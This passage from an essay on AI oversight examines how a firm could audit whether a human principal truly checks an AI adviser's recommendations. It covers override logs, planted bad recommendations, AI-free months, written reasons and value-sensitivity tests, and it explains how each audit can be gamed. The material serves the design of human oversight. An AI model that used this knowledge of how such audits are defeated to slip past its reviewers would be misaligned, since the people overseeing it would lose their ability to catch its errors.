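The easiest audit is a log of how often the principal overrides the adviser. It measures the agreement rate, so it has all of that figure's weaknesses, and it becomes a formality as soon as somebody sets a target. Suppose the furniture maker's bank wants her to override 3% of 200 recommendations, one of which is bad. If she can't tell which, she will reject six at random, with a 3% chance of including the bad one. Her log will look better, but her firm will usually lose six good recommendations. A log is more useful when it also records how long she spent, what she opened and which decisions she sent back with questions, although she can leave a document open without reading it.

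A firm can directly measure how often someone catches bad recommendations by planting some, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. A small firm has trouble planting enough of them. An owner who catches only 74% of mistakes still has about a one in twenty chance of catching all ten of ten planted mistakes. To rule out a detection rate below about 90% with the same confidence, she would have to catch thirty out of thirty. She gets only 100 real recommendations a year, so thirty plants would make up nearly a quarter of everything she read. At a firm with 200 real recommendations a day, thirty plants in a month would be less than 1% of the total.

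The planted plans also have to contain the kinds of mistakes that matter. If the mistake is always a wrong delivery record, she will learn to check only delivery records before signing, and she will look vigilant in the audit. A better test would be a plan whose facts are all true but which serves another owner's aims, or a shortlist that leaves out the best plan. The person designing the test would have to know her aims independently of the adviser, so her foreman might do it better than a software company. Somebody must also make sure that no planted plan takes effect if she signs it.

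A month without the AI tests whether a person who relies on it still has the skill to catch mistakes. It doesn't show how often she catches them when the AI is advising her, because that also depends on attention, and she will pay attention when she knows she is on her own. If her choices differ from what the AI would have recommended, she may have different aims, or she may have known less. She could easily defeat the audit by holding it in a quiet month and postponing difficult decisions until it ends. If the auditor picks the month at random, she can't plan around it, but the firm may then have to make a serious decision without its best source of information.

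Asking the person to state her reasons comes closest to testing value sensitivity, because the reasons are supposed to reflect her own values. But by itself it tests very little, since she can copy the adviser's explanation or have the adviser write one in her style. The ICO's advice to keep a record of human involvement also gives firms a motive to produce such records in bulk. She should at least write her reasons before she sees the recommendation.

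If the decision-maker writes that she chose the faster plan because speed matters most this year, the auditor can tell the adviser that staff welfare matters most and ask again. Repeating this for twenty past decisions gives a rough estimate of value sensitivity, or how much the adviser's plans depend on her stated aims. The auditor can also show her the original and altered plans on different days. If the plans change with her stated aims but she signs both versions, her aims are influencing the firm's decisions through her instructions to the adviser, and her signature adds nothing.
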